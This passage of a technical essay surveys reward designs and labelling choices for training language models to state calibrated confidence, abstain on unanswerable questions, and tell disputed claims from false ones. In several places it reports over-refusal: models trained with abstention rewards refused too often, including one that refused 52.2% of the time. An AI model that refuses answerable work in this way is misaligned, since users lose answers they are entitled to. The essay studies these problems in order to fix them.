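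Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on competition maths problems. Every question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. After training on only answerable problems, the models refused at most 16% of the questions in any of three test sets of unanswerable questions, and usually 2% or less. The researchers say such training can cut refusal rates by more than 80%.

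Removing a detail from a math problem can leave it without a single answer. In one altered problem, a set of consecutive positive integers is on a blackboard and someone erases one. The rest average 35 7/17, and the model has to say which number is gone. In the original, the numbers start at 1, so the answer is 7. Without that detail, 7, 21, 37 and 40 all fit, depending on how many numbers there were. After ordinary training, a model assumed there were 18 and answered 37.

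AbstentionBench has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues used it to compare two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. On average, the reasoning models abstained on 24% fewer of the questions that called for it, and they did worse even on maths and science. When the researchers let one reasoning model, s1.1, reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention rate stayed flat on one maths set and fell on another.

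Both of those models learned to reason by imitating written examples, so they are indirect evidence about the effect of rewards. The Tülu 3 models are more direct evidence, because their developers released a copy from each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved during the supervised and preference stages, except on questions with missing context, and then got worse during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

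The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, but *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in reasoning models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All of them were worse at abstaining than at answering, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. The ordinary versions of the same models were, overall, better at abstaining than at answering. The researchers also had 83 people judge whether questions from the same benchmarks were answerable, and every reasoning model was worse than these people at recognising the unanswerable ones.

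The models often detect the problem. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models identified the missing information within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning but continued reasoning anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found doubts in the reasoning that did not appear in the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain.

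None of these experiments used a confidence reward. RLCR might do less damage because it rewards low confidence on a bad guess, but a model trained only on answerable questions still gets no reward for pointing out that a question has no answer.

### Arbitrary labels and labels of 0.5

A developer who keeps the questions about Cleopatra has to label them. If the developer labels every unsupported claim "false", the model scores best by stating a confidence of 0 for both "Cleopatra ate figs that morning" and "Cleopatra did not eat figs that morning", although one of them must be true. If the developer picks each label by coin flip, the best confidence is 0.5 until the model memorises the labels.

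Labelling each claim 0.5 gives the same result without the noise, and the confidences for a claim and its negation correctly add up to 1. But the labels become inconsistent when there are more than two possibilities. If ten claims each name a different food as the only thing she ate, their confidences add up to 5, when the total can't exceed 1. An unresolvable claim would also get the same confidence as a fair coin landing heads, or a claim that half the annotators endorse.

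The result is worse when the model writes its own answers. If 0.5 replaces the match m in RLCR's reward, any answer, whether "figs" or "a bicycle", earns 0.5 when the model states a confidence of 0.5. The reward therefore does nothing to discourage invented answers.

### Abstention rewards with a threshold

A developer can reward the model for declining to answer instead of labelling the question. Kalai and colleagues proposed doing this with exams that have an announced confidence threshold t. The model scores best by answering only when its confidence is above t.

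*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* describes an attempt to train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on maths problems this way, with a new random threshold in each prompt. The model should have refused more often at higher thresholds, but its refusal rate hardly changed. It refused too often at a threshold of 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and still gave wrong answers at the top of the range. The researchers concluded that varying the threshold made the training signal too noisy, and had the model state a confidence instead.

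A fixed threshold is simpler but teaches the model less about its confidence. Damani and colleagues tested giving half a mark for "I don't know", which makes abstaining worthwhile below a confidence of 0.5. After training a model this way, they told it never to abstain and asked for its confidence. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, compared with 0.37 for the copy trained only for correctness and 0.03 for RLCR. They explain that this reward only teaches the model whether its confidence is above or below the threshold. They also warn that a model that learns to abstain on hard questions may stop attempting them and never learn to solve them.

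Even a model that followed the threshold perfectly would give the same reply to questions whose answers it doesn't know and questions nobody can answer. With a threshold of 0.5, it should say "I don't know" about the forgotten botanist's birthplace, where its best guess has a one in ten chance of being right, and also about Cleopatra's breakfast. Someone who gets that reply can't tell whether it's worth trying to look the answer up.

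### Accepting "cannot be determined" as the correct answer

If the label is "cannot be determined", RLCR rewards that answer like any other correct answer. Let u be the probability that the label is "cannot be determined", and p the probability that the model's best ordinary answer is right if the question has an answer. The ordinary answer matches the label with probability (1 − u)p, so the model gets a higher expected reward by saying "cannot be determined" when u > (1 − u)p.

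For Cleopatra's breakfast, u might be 0.97, and the best response is "cannot be determined" at a confidence of 0.97. For the botanist, u might be 0.02 and p 0.1, so the best response is to name a town at a confidence of about 0.10. A user can now tell these two cases apart. For a harder question, where u is 0.1 and p is 0.05, the best response is "cannot be determined" at a confidence of 0.10. That is an odd response to give a user, but the user can see from the low number that the model's verdict is uncertain.

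This difference disappears when the model doesn't state a confidence. In a second set of experiments, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave full reward for answering "I don't know" to those. The table shows how often each model refused to answer the questions in three sets of unanswerable test questions, when trained without and with these replacements.

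| Model | Maths word problems | Factual questions | Altered competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |

This small change to the data had a large effect on every model except the smallest, which learned little, and the effect carried over from maths to facts. The change also lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 90% to 85% on school maths problems and from 57% to 50% on a set of competition problems, though accuracy stayed at 72% on MATH-500.

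The refusals don't show that a model can identify unanswerable questions. A model that has learned only that one in ten problems has been altered, but can't identify which, does best to refuse any problem it has less than an 11% chance of solving. "I don't know" then covers both unanswerable problems and very hard ones.

The labels also contained errors. OpenAI's o3-mini had altered the problems to make them unanswerable, but when two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, only about 87% of the altered problems were. With a confidence reward, a model that couldn't spot the mislabeled problems would earn the most reward by answering "cannot be determined" at a confidence of about 0.87, even when it was sure that something was missing.

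This reward also doesn't depend on the model's reason for refusing. A model trained with the unanswerable problems correctly refused the blackboard question, but it said that infinitely many combinations of numbers fit, when only four do.

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) also rewards the model for explaining why a question can't be answered. On an unanswerable question, the model gets a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it correctly says what is missing, which a second model checks against a reference explanation. One question asks for the value of x² + y but never defines y, and the model must point that out to get the full reward. The paper reports that its 3-billion-parameter model handles unanswerable questions about as well as much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1.

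On answerable questions, the reward is −1 for "I don't know", 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one, so a model that doesn't know the answer should guess rather than say so. Even a model with no chance of answering correctly should refuse only if it thinks the question is more likely unanswerable than not. This keeps "I don't know" mostly for questions without an answer, but it brings back the guessing that confidence rewards were supposed to discourage. If the model also had to state its confidence, it would at least give a low number when it guessed.

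Tsvilodub and colleagues counted abstention as the correct answer to unanswerable questions and deducted reward for reasoning that continued after the model had detected that something was missing. The average gain in abstention is 14.7% in their abstract and 0.175 in their results section. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 0.03. Training without the deduction also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by 0.02, so much of the benefit probably came from including unanswerable questions.

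The right share of unanswerable questions to include in training is hard to determine. Shi and colleagues used 10% in their main experiment, *Abstain-R1* used about 30%, and Tsvilodub and colleagues used about 60%. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which studied models that search for information, found that adding unanswerable questions could fail in two ways. A model trained from scratch with reinforcement learning refused too often, 52.2% of the time, while one that had first learned from examples still answered the unanswerable questions. The share also affects the stated confidence. If 30% of the training questions but only 3% of users' questions are unanswerable, the model will say "cannot be determined" too often and too confidently.

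Developers also need to be careful about which questions they label "cannot be determined". AbstentionBench counts a response as an abstention if it admits ignorance, asks for clarification, corrects a premise or presents several perspectives. It treats abstention as correct for questions with unknown answers, but also for subjective questions and morally ambiguous choices. This is reasonable for testing whether models answer too readily, but using a single label for all these cases in training would teach the model to describe a disputed claim and a lost fact in the same way. Developers could avoid this with separate labels such as "the prompt omits something", "the premise is false", "no evidence survives" and "informed people disagree", and they usually know which one applies.

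### Annulled forecasts

Forecasting questions are attractive training data because events eventually provide the labels. But some questions never get a label, because the event is cancelled or the wording doesn't cover what happened. Metaculus, a forecasting site, annuls such questions and leaves them out of its scores. Manifold, where people bet with play money, cancels the bets. Polymarket sometimes settles a question as half "yes" and half "no".

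The choice changes the best confidence to state. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the home team wins the final, a 50% chance that it plays but doesn't win, and a 20% chance that the organisers cancel the match.

| Treatment of a cancelled match | Best confidence in "the home team will win" | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the question | 0.375 | The chance of a win if the match takes place |
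| Label it "no" | 0.30 | The chance that the team plays and wins |
| Label it 0.5 | 0.40 | The chance of a win plus half the chance of cancellation |

Dropping the question or labelling it "no" gives a number that a developer can explain to users. The 0.40 is what a bet would be worth if unresolvable questions were settled half-and-half, which is useful to traders but to few other people.

Dropping annulled questions causes more trouble when the reason for annulment is connected to the outcome. For example, a question about whether a company will report a loss might be annulled if the company goes bankrupt before publishing its accounts. The remaining questions are about companies that survived, so a model trained on them learns to give investors too low a probability of a loss. Also asking the model whether each question will be annulled fixes this, because that always has a definite answer.

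### Claims that may be neither true nor false

Some claims may lack a label even in principle. If a man's hair has thinned to the point where "He is bald" is neither clearly true nor clearly false, examining his scalp further won't settle the question. Some philosophers hold that baldness begins at an exact but undiscoverable number of hairs, so the claim has a label of 1 or 0 that nobody can supply, as with Cleopatra's figs. Others think there is no fact either way, and they disagree about what degree of belief, or credence, the claim deserves.

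*Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (Field, 2000) argues that someone who regards a claim as indeterminate should have little credence in it and little in its negation, so that the two add up to less than 1. In the clearest cases, both are 0. A developer could train a model to do this by labelling both "He is bald" and "He is not bald" as 0. The Brier score allows this because it scores each claim separately. But a confidence of 0 would then mean only that the claim is not definitely true, and users could no longer infer that its negation is certain.

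If truth instead comes in degrees, "He is bald" might be half true and have a label of 0.5. A model that stated 0.5 would then have a Brier penalty of 0, whereas stating 0.5 for a coin toss would give it a penalty of 0.25. The developer would see the difference in the scores, but a user would see 0.5 both times.

Caie argues in *Belief and Indeterminacy* (2012) that if it is indeterminate whether a man is bald, it should also be indeterminate whether a rational person believes that he is. He rejects the alternative of having low credence both that the man is bald and that he is not. On his view, no single number describes the right attitude, so a scoring rule has no correct answer to reward, and the claim has to be left out of the confidence reward.

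Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, argues that when the outcome of a choice is indeterminate, a rational person settles the matter arbitrarily and sticks to that decision in later choices. The equivalent for a dataset would be to flip a coin once to decide whether a man with thinning hair counts as bald, and label every question about his baldness accordingly. The labels would be consistent, but if the coin landed on "bald", a model that learned them would be as certain that he is bald as it is about a man with no hair.

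## Asking the model for more than one number

Even after a developer has corrected the wrong labels, kept the contested ones and marked the unresolvable questions, the model gives only one number for each claim. Asking for more numbers requires extra labels and gives the model more to get wrong, so it is worth checking first whether anyone needs the additional numbers.

### The case for a single probability

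Suppose a ticket costs 5p and pays £1 if the label on a claim is "true". For each of the four example claims, the label has a 10% chance of being "true", so the ticket is worth 10p and a buyer should take it, whether the 10% comes from mistakes, disagreement, ignorance or a die roll.

The same goes for any decision whose payoff depends only on the label. If an action has payoff u₁ when the label is "true" and u₀ when it is "false", its average payoff is πu₁ + (1 − π)u₀, where π is the chance of a "true" label. Two claims with the same π therefore have the same best action, and an accurate π is all anyone needs from the model to choose it.

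Most people ask a model about a claim to decide what to do, not to bet on its label. Suppose an editor has to print a verdict on each claim, a wrong verdict costs £100, and a library search costs £5. For claim C, printing "false" without searching loses £10 on average, so the search is worth the money. For claim A, the search is a waste, because the claim is plainly false and the 10% comes only from careless annotators. For claim B, the editor would find arguments on both sides and should report both. For claim D, the editor can only print the odds, because no book gives the result of the next roll.

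A defender of the single probability can reply that the editor asked for the wrong one. The probability that a reference work would confirm the claim is also a single number, and the editor could use it to decide whether to search. This reply is fair, and it implies that any extra number must be the probability of a further event, with training data that records whether that event happened. The written analysis in RLCR doesn't qualify, because the reward doesn't depend on its content.

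### Several answers, each with its own confidence

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extend RLCR to a model that lists K different answers and states a confidence for each. The label is a list of valid answers, which may contain only one. Write mᵢ for the match (1 if answer i is on the list, 0 if it is not) and qᵢ for the confidence in that answer. The reward is

(sum of the mᵢ) − (average of the (qᵢ − mᵢ)²)

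Suppose the model lists three answers with confidences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the first is valid. It gets 1 for the match and loses (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01)/3, for a reward of about 0.91. With one answer and one valid label, the formula is the same as RLCR's.

The incentives also carry over. An answer with probability p of being valid, stated at confidence p, adds p − p(1 − p)/K to the average reward. This amount grows with p and is never negative, so the model earns the most by listing the K answers most likely to be valid, with honest confidences. It gains nothing by listing nonsense at confidence 0.

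The confidences may add up to more than 1 only if the question can have several valid answers. If a patient has a fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, appendicitis and a kidney stone are rival explanations, so confidences of 0.6 and 0.3 make sense but 0.9 and 0.8 do not. If the question is which tests to order, a blood count and a urine test may both be appropriate, so 0.9 and 0.8 are fine. Puri and colleagues limit the total to 1 when a question has a single valid answer and drop the limit when it can have several. In both cases, the total is the expected number of valid answers in the list, by the model's own estimates.

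They trained copies of Qwen3-8B on three kinds of task. DDXPlus gives a patient's details and symptoms, and the label is a list of plausible diagnoses. HotpotQA-Modified is the question set with missing paragraphs. MBPP consists of short programming tasks, each of which several programs can solve. The table compares ordinary RLCR, sampled three times, with the new version, which lists three answers in one response.

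| Task and training | Correct answers in a set of three | First answer correct | Calibration error of the first answer | Tokens (word fragments) used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus, one answer | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 | 1,378 |
| DDXPlus, three answers | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 | 510 |
| HotpotQA-Modified, one answer | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 | 1,782 |
| HotpotQA-Modified, three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 | 622 |
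| MBPP, one answer | 0.89 | 27% | 0.53 | 518 |
| MBPP, three answers | 1.38 | 48% | 0.37 | 251 |

Puri and colleagues call the first column of results "coverage". Their formula defines coverage as a share of the three answers, but the MBPP figure is above 1, so the column must be a count.

On DDXPlus, the longer list raised coverage from 0.65 to 0.77 but lowered the accuracy of the first answer by 12 percentage points. The reward gives the same credit for a valid diagnosis in third place as in first, which may be why training improved the first answer less. The model also has to be trained to list several diagnoses. Merely prompting the single-answer RLCR model to give three produced coverage of 0.49, and the first was right only 32% of the time.

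The HotpotQA result is more worrying for anyone who wants to use the confidences. The right answer was among the three only 27% of the time, so the three confidences should have added up to about 0.27 on average. But the model strongly tended to make them add up to 1, and training didn't correct this, even though the reward is highest when the confidences are accurate. The calibration error of the first answer was more than twice that of ordinary RLCR.

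For the example claims, the benefit depends on what the developer puts on the list. With one sampled label per claim, the only possible answers are "true" and "false", so confidences of 0.1 and 0.9 contain no more information than 0.1 alone. Rewriting the claims as open questions doesn't distinguish C from D either, since the model would name three towns or three faces of the die at 0.1 each.

A dispute becomes visible only if the list of valid answers includes every answer that a qualified annotator defends. With a large panel and the slips removed, "true" and "false" are both valid for claim B, so the model should state a confidence near 1 for each. Only "false" is valid for claim A. A total near 2 clearly indicates a dispute, but "valid" no longer means "correct", and a user who sees full confidence in two contradictory answers will need an explanation. If the developer leaves the slips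 in, the total can't distinguish the two claims, because "true" gets onto the list equally often for both.

### Why one label cannot reward an honest account of ignorance

The developer could instead ask the model how sure it is of the 0.1. For the die, an honest model would assign all its belief to a probability of exactly 0.1. For the obscure claim, it would assign 10% of its belief to a probability of 1 and 90% to a probability of 0, because the claim is already either true or false. Such an answer is called a second-order distribution, a distribution over probabilities.

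Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, looked for a score that would reward a model for reporting this distribution honestly when each item has one label. They concluded that there seems to be none. The reason is the same one that stops a full set of answer probabilities from revealing the source of the doubt. Write L(R, true) and L(R, false) for the penalties on a report R under the two possible labels. The average penalty is

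0.1 × L(R, true) + 0.9 × L(R, false)

for both the die and the obscure claim. Whichever report scores best for one also scores best for the other, although the honest reports are different.

Their printed theorem goes further than this argument and, in one respect, too far. According to the theorem, every score will sometimes penalise honesty if either of two sets of conditions holds. But a developer could apply the Brier score to the average of the reported distribution. This meets the first set of conditions and never penalises an honest report. It doesn't favour one either, because it ignores everything in the report except the average. The practical conclusion therefore holds without special conditions.

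Bengs and colleagues infer that a model can learn this kind of uncertainty only by starting from prior assumptions, since nobody observes a claim's true probability. That is right for data with one label per item, but it may not hold when items have a second label.

### Predicting two labels for the same claim

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, explain the idea with a model that looks at a group of X-rays and gives each a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. Every scan may be ambiguous, or half may clearly show that a cast is needed and half clearly show that it isn't, with the model unable to tell which are which. With one doctor's opinion per scan, the answer is "yes" half the time in either case. With two independent opinions per scan, the doctors disagree half the time if the scans are ambiguous and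 never if they are clear.

The same test works on the example claims if two randomly chosen annotators label each one separately and the two labels for claim D come from two rolls of the die.

| Claim | Chance that a label is "true" | Chance that both labels are "true" | Chance of a second "true" after a first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: plainly false, with slips | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| B: one in ten endorses it | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
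| C: obscure but settled | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| D: two rolls of a die | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

For claim C, the two annotators look up the same fact, so their labels always agree. For the other claims, knowing the first label doesn't help the model predict the second.

With a simple reward, the model would state q, the chance that the first label is "true", and r, the chance that both labels are, and would receive a Brier penalty on each. The table gives the best values of q and r. At those values, r − q² measures ignorance. It is 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09 for claim C and zero for every other claim. The total uncertainty about claim C, π(1 − π), is also 0.09, so all of it is ignorance.

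In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) apply a logarithmic score to whole pairs of labels and let the model "cheat" by seeing one label before it predicts the other. An expert gains nothing from seeing the first label, so the improvement in the model's prediction shows how much it didn't know. They prove that a model with calibrated predictions of pairs also gives the right variance for the true probabilities among items it can't tell apart, which they call second-order calibration. They also prove the converse.

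They tested it on the CIFAR-10H photographs. A network's predicted variance should equal its actual squared error in estimating the annotator shares. The best network trained on pairs predicted 0.054, and the actual error was 0.052. A group of eight ordinary networks, whose disagreement is a common measure of ignorance, predicted 0.014 when the error was 0.053. They then made the task harder by scrambling part of each image and adding classes. The ordinary networks' error rose to 0.148, but their prediction stayed at 0.014. The pair-trained network predicted 0.153, and its actual error was 0.150.

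Those networks output a table of probabilities for ten categories. For text, Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π", with randomly chosen true statements as the responses. They measured confidence by dividing the probability of a statement before peeking by its probability after, so 1 means that the peek added no information. For digit 2,506, which the model hadn't learned, "That's spelled S E V E N" got 0.094 and "That's an even number" got 0.53. These are close to the one in ten and one in two chances of guessing correctly, even though the model could have phrased either statement in many ways. But calibration over pairs of sentences is difficult, and some confidences came out above 1, with values of around 10,000 for a few malformed statements.

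### What pairs need, and what they miss

The second label has to come from repeating whatever process made the first one uncertain. If two people watch the same roll of the die, their labels always agree, so claim D looks like claim C. Copying one annotator's verdict into both columns makes every claim look like claim C. Some events happen only once, so no second label exists. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of a patient's health outcome.

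Developers can use pairs without retraining the model. Ahdritz and colleagues also describe a method that starts from a finished model, groups items by its predictions and collects several labels for a sample from each group. Suppose a developer gathers two labels for each of 1,000 claims that the model rates at 0.1. If about 100 claims were labeled "true" both times, that would mean the whole group is like claim C. About 10 would mean that none of the group is, and 55 would mean that half the uncertainty is ignorance. The counts describe only the group, however. The model still gives claims B and C the same number, so a user who asks about one of them learns only the average for claims rated 0.1.

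More than two labels per item reveal more about how the true probabilities vary within a group. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that two labels are enough when the Brier score measures the spread, but estimating the entropy used with logarithmic scores requires more. On CIFAR-10H, their entropy estimates kept improving beyond two labels.

Labels from different people can't separate claims A, B and D, however many are collected, because the chance that k labels are all "true" is 0.1 to the power k for each claim. The same limit applies to the photographs. The images where Ahdritz and colleagues found the most ignorance were mostly odd angles and close crops that people recognise easily. Most of those with the greatest spread were poor or ambiguous pictures, but one showed a cat in someone's arms and didn't look ambiguous. Annotators had still disagreed about it, and the labels don't show why.

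Repeat labels from the same person can do this, and a developer could also train a model to predict them. The best probability to give for two "true" labels would then be 0.01 for claim A and close to 0.1 for claim B. However, people who remember their first answer may repeat a slip.

The zero for claim B means that the model has learned what share of annotators endorse the claim. There may still be more to learn about whether the claim is true. If the model can't distinguish claims with no support from claims with 20% support, and sees them equally often, r is 0.02 and its measured ignorance about the annotators is 0.01. Similarly, Johnson and colleagues define a statistical hallucination as a response that the source of the labels would never give, so neither a minority view nor a common mistake counts as one.

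### A third verdict

Pairs can't identify a dispute, so a developer who wants the model to report disputes has to include them in the labels. The simplest way is to allow three verdicts, "true", "false" and "disputed", and have the model state a probability for each, with the three adding up to 1. The multi-class Brier score adds the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the label, which is 1 for the recorded verdict and 0 for the other two. As with two verdicts, the average penalty is lowest when the model states the true chance of each label.

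Suppose the model gives claim B a probability of 0.05 for "true", 0.15 for "false" and 0.80 for "disputed". If the label is "disputed", the penalty is 0.05² + 0.15² + 0.20² = 0.065. If the label is "false", the penalty is 0.05² + 0.85² + 0.80² = 1.365. A model that gives 0.1 for "true", 0.9 for "false" and 0 for "disputed" gets a penalty of 1.82 when the label is "disputed".

The verdict also fixes the problem with answers in the model's own words. If the label is "disputed" and the checker accepts "informed people disagree about this" as a match, that response earns 0.9975 at a confidence of 0.95, whereas it previously lost reward.

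A model that simply doesn't know the answer can't reduce its penalty by saying "disputed", as it can by saying "I don't know". For claim C, the honest probabilities are 0.1, 0.9 and 0, where the last is for "disputed", and the average penalty is 0.18. Changing them to 0, 0.5 and 0.5 raises the average penalty to 0.60, because claims like C are never labeled "disputed".

The third verdict, "disputed", can separate slips from disputes only as well as the labelling does. If experts apply it after reading the annotators' reasons, "disputed" gets a probability near 1 for claim B and near 0 for claim A. Suppose the developer instead marks a claim as disputed whenever a panel of ten is not unanimous, and otherwise records the panel's verdict. Slips split the panel on claim A as often as dissent splits it on claim B, so the best probabilities for both claims are about 0 for "true", 0.35 for "false"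 and 0.65 for "disputed". Requiring at least three dissenting votes lowers the 0.65 to 0.07 for both claims.

It also has two gaps. Claims C and D still get the same probabilities, because neither is disputed. And a claim with one dissenter in ten gets the same verdict as one that splits experts evenly. A developer who has the annotator shares can ask the model to give them as a further number, scored only when the label is "disputed". The developer must also decide how large and how well qualified a minority must be for the verdict to be "disputed" rather than "false", and should write that rule down, because the model will learn it.

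### Ranges of probability

A range seems a natural way to show ignorance, since the model could give exactly 0.1 for the die and a range from 0 to 1 for the obscure claim. The general form of a range is a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that the model treats as possible. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024) proposes ways to measure both kinds of uncertainty in such a set. Measuring the uncertainty in a range is a separate problem from getting a model to state an honest range.

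With one label per claim, the obvious ways to reward ranges don't produce useful ones. If the Brier score is computed at the end of the range farther from the label, the best range shrinks to the single point π. If it is computed at the nearer end, the best range is always 0 to 1, which is never penalized and tells the user nothing. Adding a penalty for width avoids both extremes, but a user would still be wrong to read the width as a measure of the model's ignorance, because it depends on the size of that penalty and on π. For example, with the nearer end and a penalty of 0.1 times the width, the best range at π = 0.1 runs from about 0.06 to 0.50 for all four claims.

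Ranges work if they come from pairs. Johnson and colleagues prove that, for a model calibrated on pairs, the true probability differs from the stated one by √(V/β) or more at most a fraction β of the time, where V is the ignorance r − q². With β = 0.1, the range for claim C runs from 0 to 1, and the ranges for the other three shrink to the single value 0.1. For the group in which half the claims have no support and half have 20%, V is 0.01 and the range runs from 0 to about 0.42. This is rather wide for shares that never exceed 0.2, because the formula has to hold for any pattern of true probabilities.

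They also give a way to widen the ranges of a badly calibrated model until the guarantee holds, using a separate set of paired labels. Their demonstration used a million pairs. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over many claims and may fail for a particular one. The range is also for the probability of a label. For claim B, it would be narrow and around 0.1, which a user could easily mistake for agreement that the claim is probably false.

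### Counting readings of the question

None of these methods identifies ambiguous questions, such as the one about the tomato, which can split annotators as a dispute does. One way to detect an ambiguous question is to ask a model several clarified versions of it and see how much the answers vary. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, argue that the answers are unnecessary for this and often misleading.

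If each reading has its own answer and the model knows them all, the answers add nothing to the list of readings. If the model doesn't know the answers, it may make the same guess for every reading, which hides the ambiguity. It may also give different answers to two clarifications that mean the same thing but are worded differently, which makes a clear question look ambiguous. Either way, a number meant to describe the question partly reflects what the model doesn't know.

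Their method therefore stops before generating answers. A language model writes clarifications of the question, and the method groups those that mean the same thing. For "When did the series The Office end?", the clarifications could specify the British or the American series. The method can also estimate how likely each reading is. The entropy of the resulting distribution measures the ambiguity. It is zero for a single reading, 0.69 for two equally likely readings and 0.33 when one of the two is 90% likely.

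On three benchmarks, the best version detected ambiguous questions slightly better than methods that use answers. The chance that an ambiguous question scored higher than a clear one averaged 63.3%, compared with 60.9% for those methods. The best version also used only 1/26 to 1/4 as many output tokens, and its scores were much less correlated with measures of the model's ignorance. Random scores would reach 50%, so neither approach is reliable enough to sort a dataset without human checks.

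Nahum and colleagues count a question as ambiguous even if every reading has the same answer. "What is the tallest building in the world?" may mean the highest roof or the highest occupied floor, and they point out that the difference can matter in a follow-up question. This kind of ambiguity matters less for a confidence reward, because the label is the same under every reading.

All four example claims have one clear reading, so this measure should be zero for each. It can still help a developer find out why annotators split on a question. If the question has only one reading, the developer can rule out ambiguity and look for slips, chance or a dispute. The method needs no training, but a developer who has already sorted the splits by cause could also reward the model for stating the probability that a question has several readings.

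### Combining the numbers

No single extra number separates all four claims, but two nearly do if the model states them alongside the chance that a label is "true". These are the chance that two labels are both "true" and the chance that experts would mark the claim as disputed.

| Claim | One label "true" | Two labels "true" | Marked as disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with slips left in | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
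| A, with slips corrected | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |

The developer still has to correct the slips, because otherwise claim A looks like a die roll. This takes a moderate amount of data. Every claim needs two independent labels, but the developer needs an expert verdict only on claims where the annotators split and on a sample of the rest, to catch disputes that two labels missed. Two random annotators agree on claim B 82% of the time, so either that sample has to be fairly large or each claim needs more than two initial annotators.

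When the model only judges claims, the developer can add up the penalties, because each is lowest at the true probability and the model can choose each number separately. When the model writes its own answers, adding the penalties can bring back the incentive to give nonsense answers. On a settled question the two labels always agree, so adding the penalty for one match to the penalty for two is the same as doubling the Brier term in RLCR. Averaging the two penalties instead of adding them avoids this. The penalty for "disputed" doesn't cause this problem, because giving a worse answer doesn't change whether the question is disputed.

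## Testing whether a trained model tells a false claim from a disputed one

A developer who has paid for extra labels can't use a calibration test to check what the model learned from them. A model can be perfectly calibrated and still state 0.1 for both claim A, the plain falsehood, and claim B, the disputed claim. The developer has to check something besides the stated confidence, such as the model's verdict, its explanation or its internal activity.

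Existing experiments partly test whether a trained model can tell a false claim from a disputed one. Most test models trained without a confidence reward, and most use questions with several right answers or unclear wording, which are easier to collect than real disputes.

### Confidence scores when a question has several right answers

Tomov and colleagues proved that predicted probabilities can't reveal the source of a model's doubt, and measured how much this matters in practice. To get questions with a known distribution of answers, they took two sets of questions that have several accepted answers and counted how often each fact appears in Wikipedia. For "one essential component of the fire triangle", they found 31 mentions of heat, 32 of fuel and 25 of oxygen, so the three answers are about equally likely. The resulting sets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, contain 468 and 2,553 questions. Counts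 from other large text collections gave similar distributions.

The tests used base and chat versions of three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and seven estimates of uncertainty. One, semantic entropy, samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. Two others are probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activity. Another measures how much the three models disagree.

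A good estimate should be higher on questions where the model's predictions are further from the true distribution. The table shows how often four of the estimates rank two questions correctly, given as a range across the six models. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Estimate | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
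| Simple (linear) probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Two-layer probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

None of the seven uncertainty estimates scored above 0.67 on either set of questions with several answers. On the questions with the most evenly spread answers, many of the estimates were higher, not lower, when the model was closer to the truth. This makes sense, because a model that has learned a wide spread of answers will produce varied answers.

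Part of the fall comes from how the researchers define ignorance. A model that always answers "Elsa" when asked for a princess in *Frozen* is always right, but by their measure it is badly wrong, because it never says "Anna". The result still shows that a developer shouldn't read varied answers as a sign of ignorance when a question may have several answers, but it doesn't show that the estimates fail to find incorrect answers.

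### Unclear questions can make a model look sure

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) compared sources of uncertainty using closely related questions. They built 539 sets of three questions, which GPT-5 drafted and people checked. One question in each set has a single right answer, another accepts any of several answers, and the third leaves out a detail needed to answer it. For example, a question about the first club to win three named football cups becomes a question about "all three of those tournaments".

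The researchers tested 16 ways of measuring uncertainty on five models, including GPT-4.1. They scored each method by how much the remaining answers improve when the most uncertain ones are discarded first, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The most relevant method here is stated confidence, in which the model is shown its own answer and gives the probability that the answer is right.

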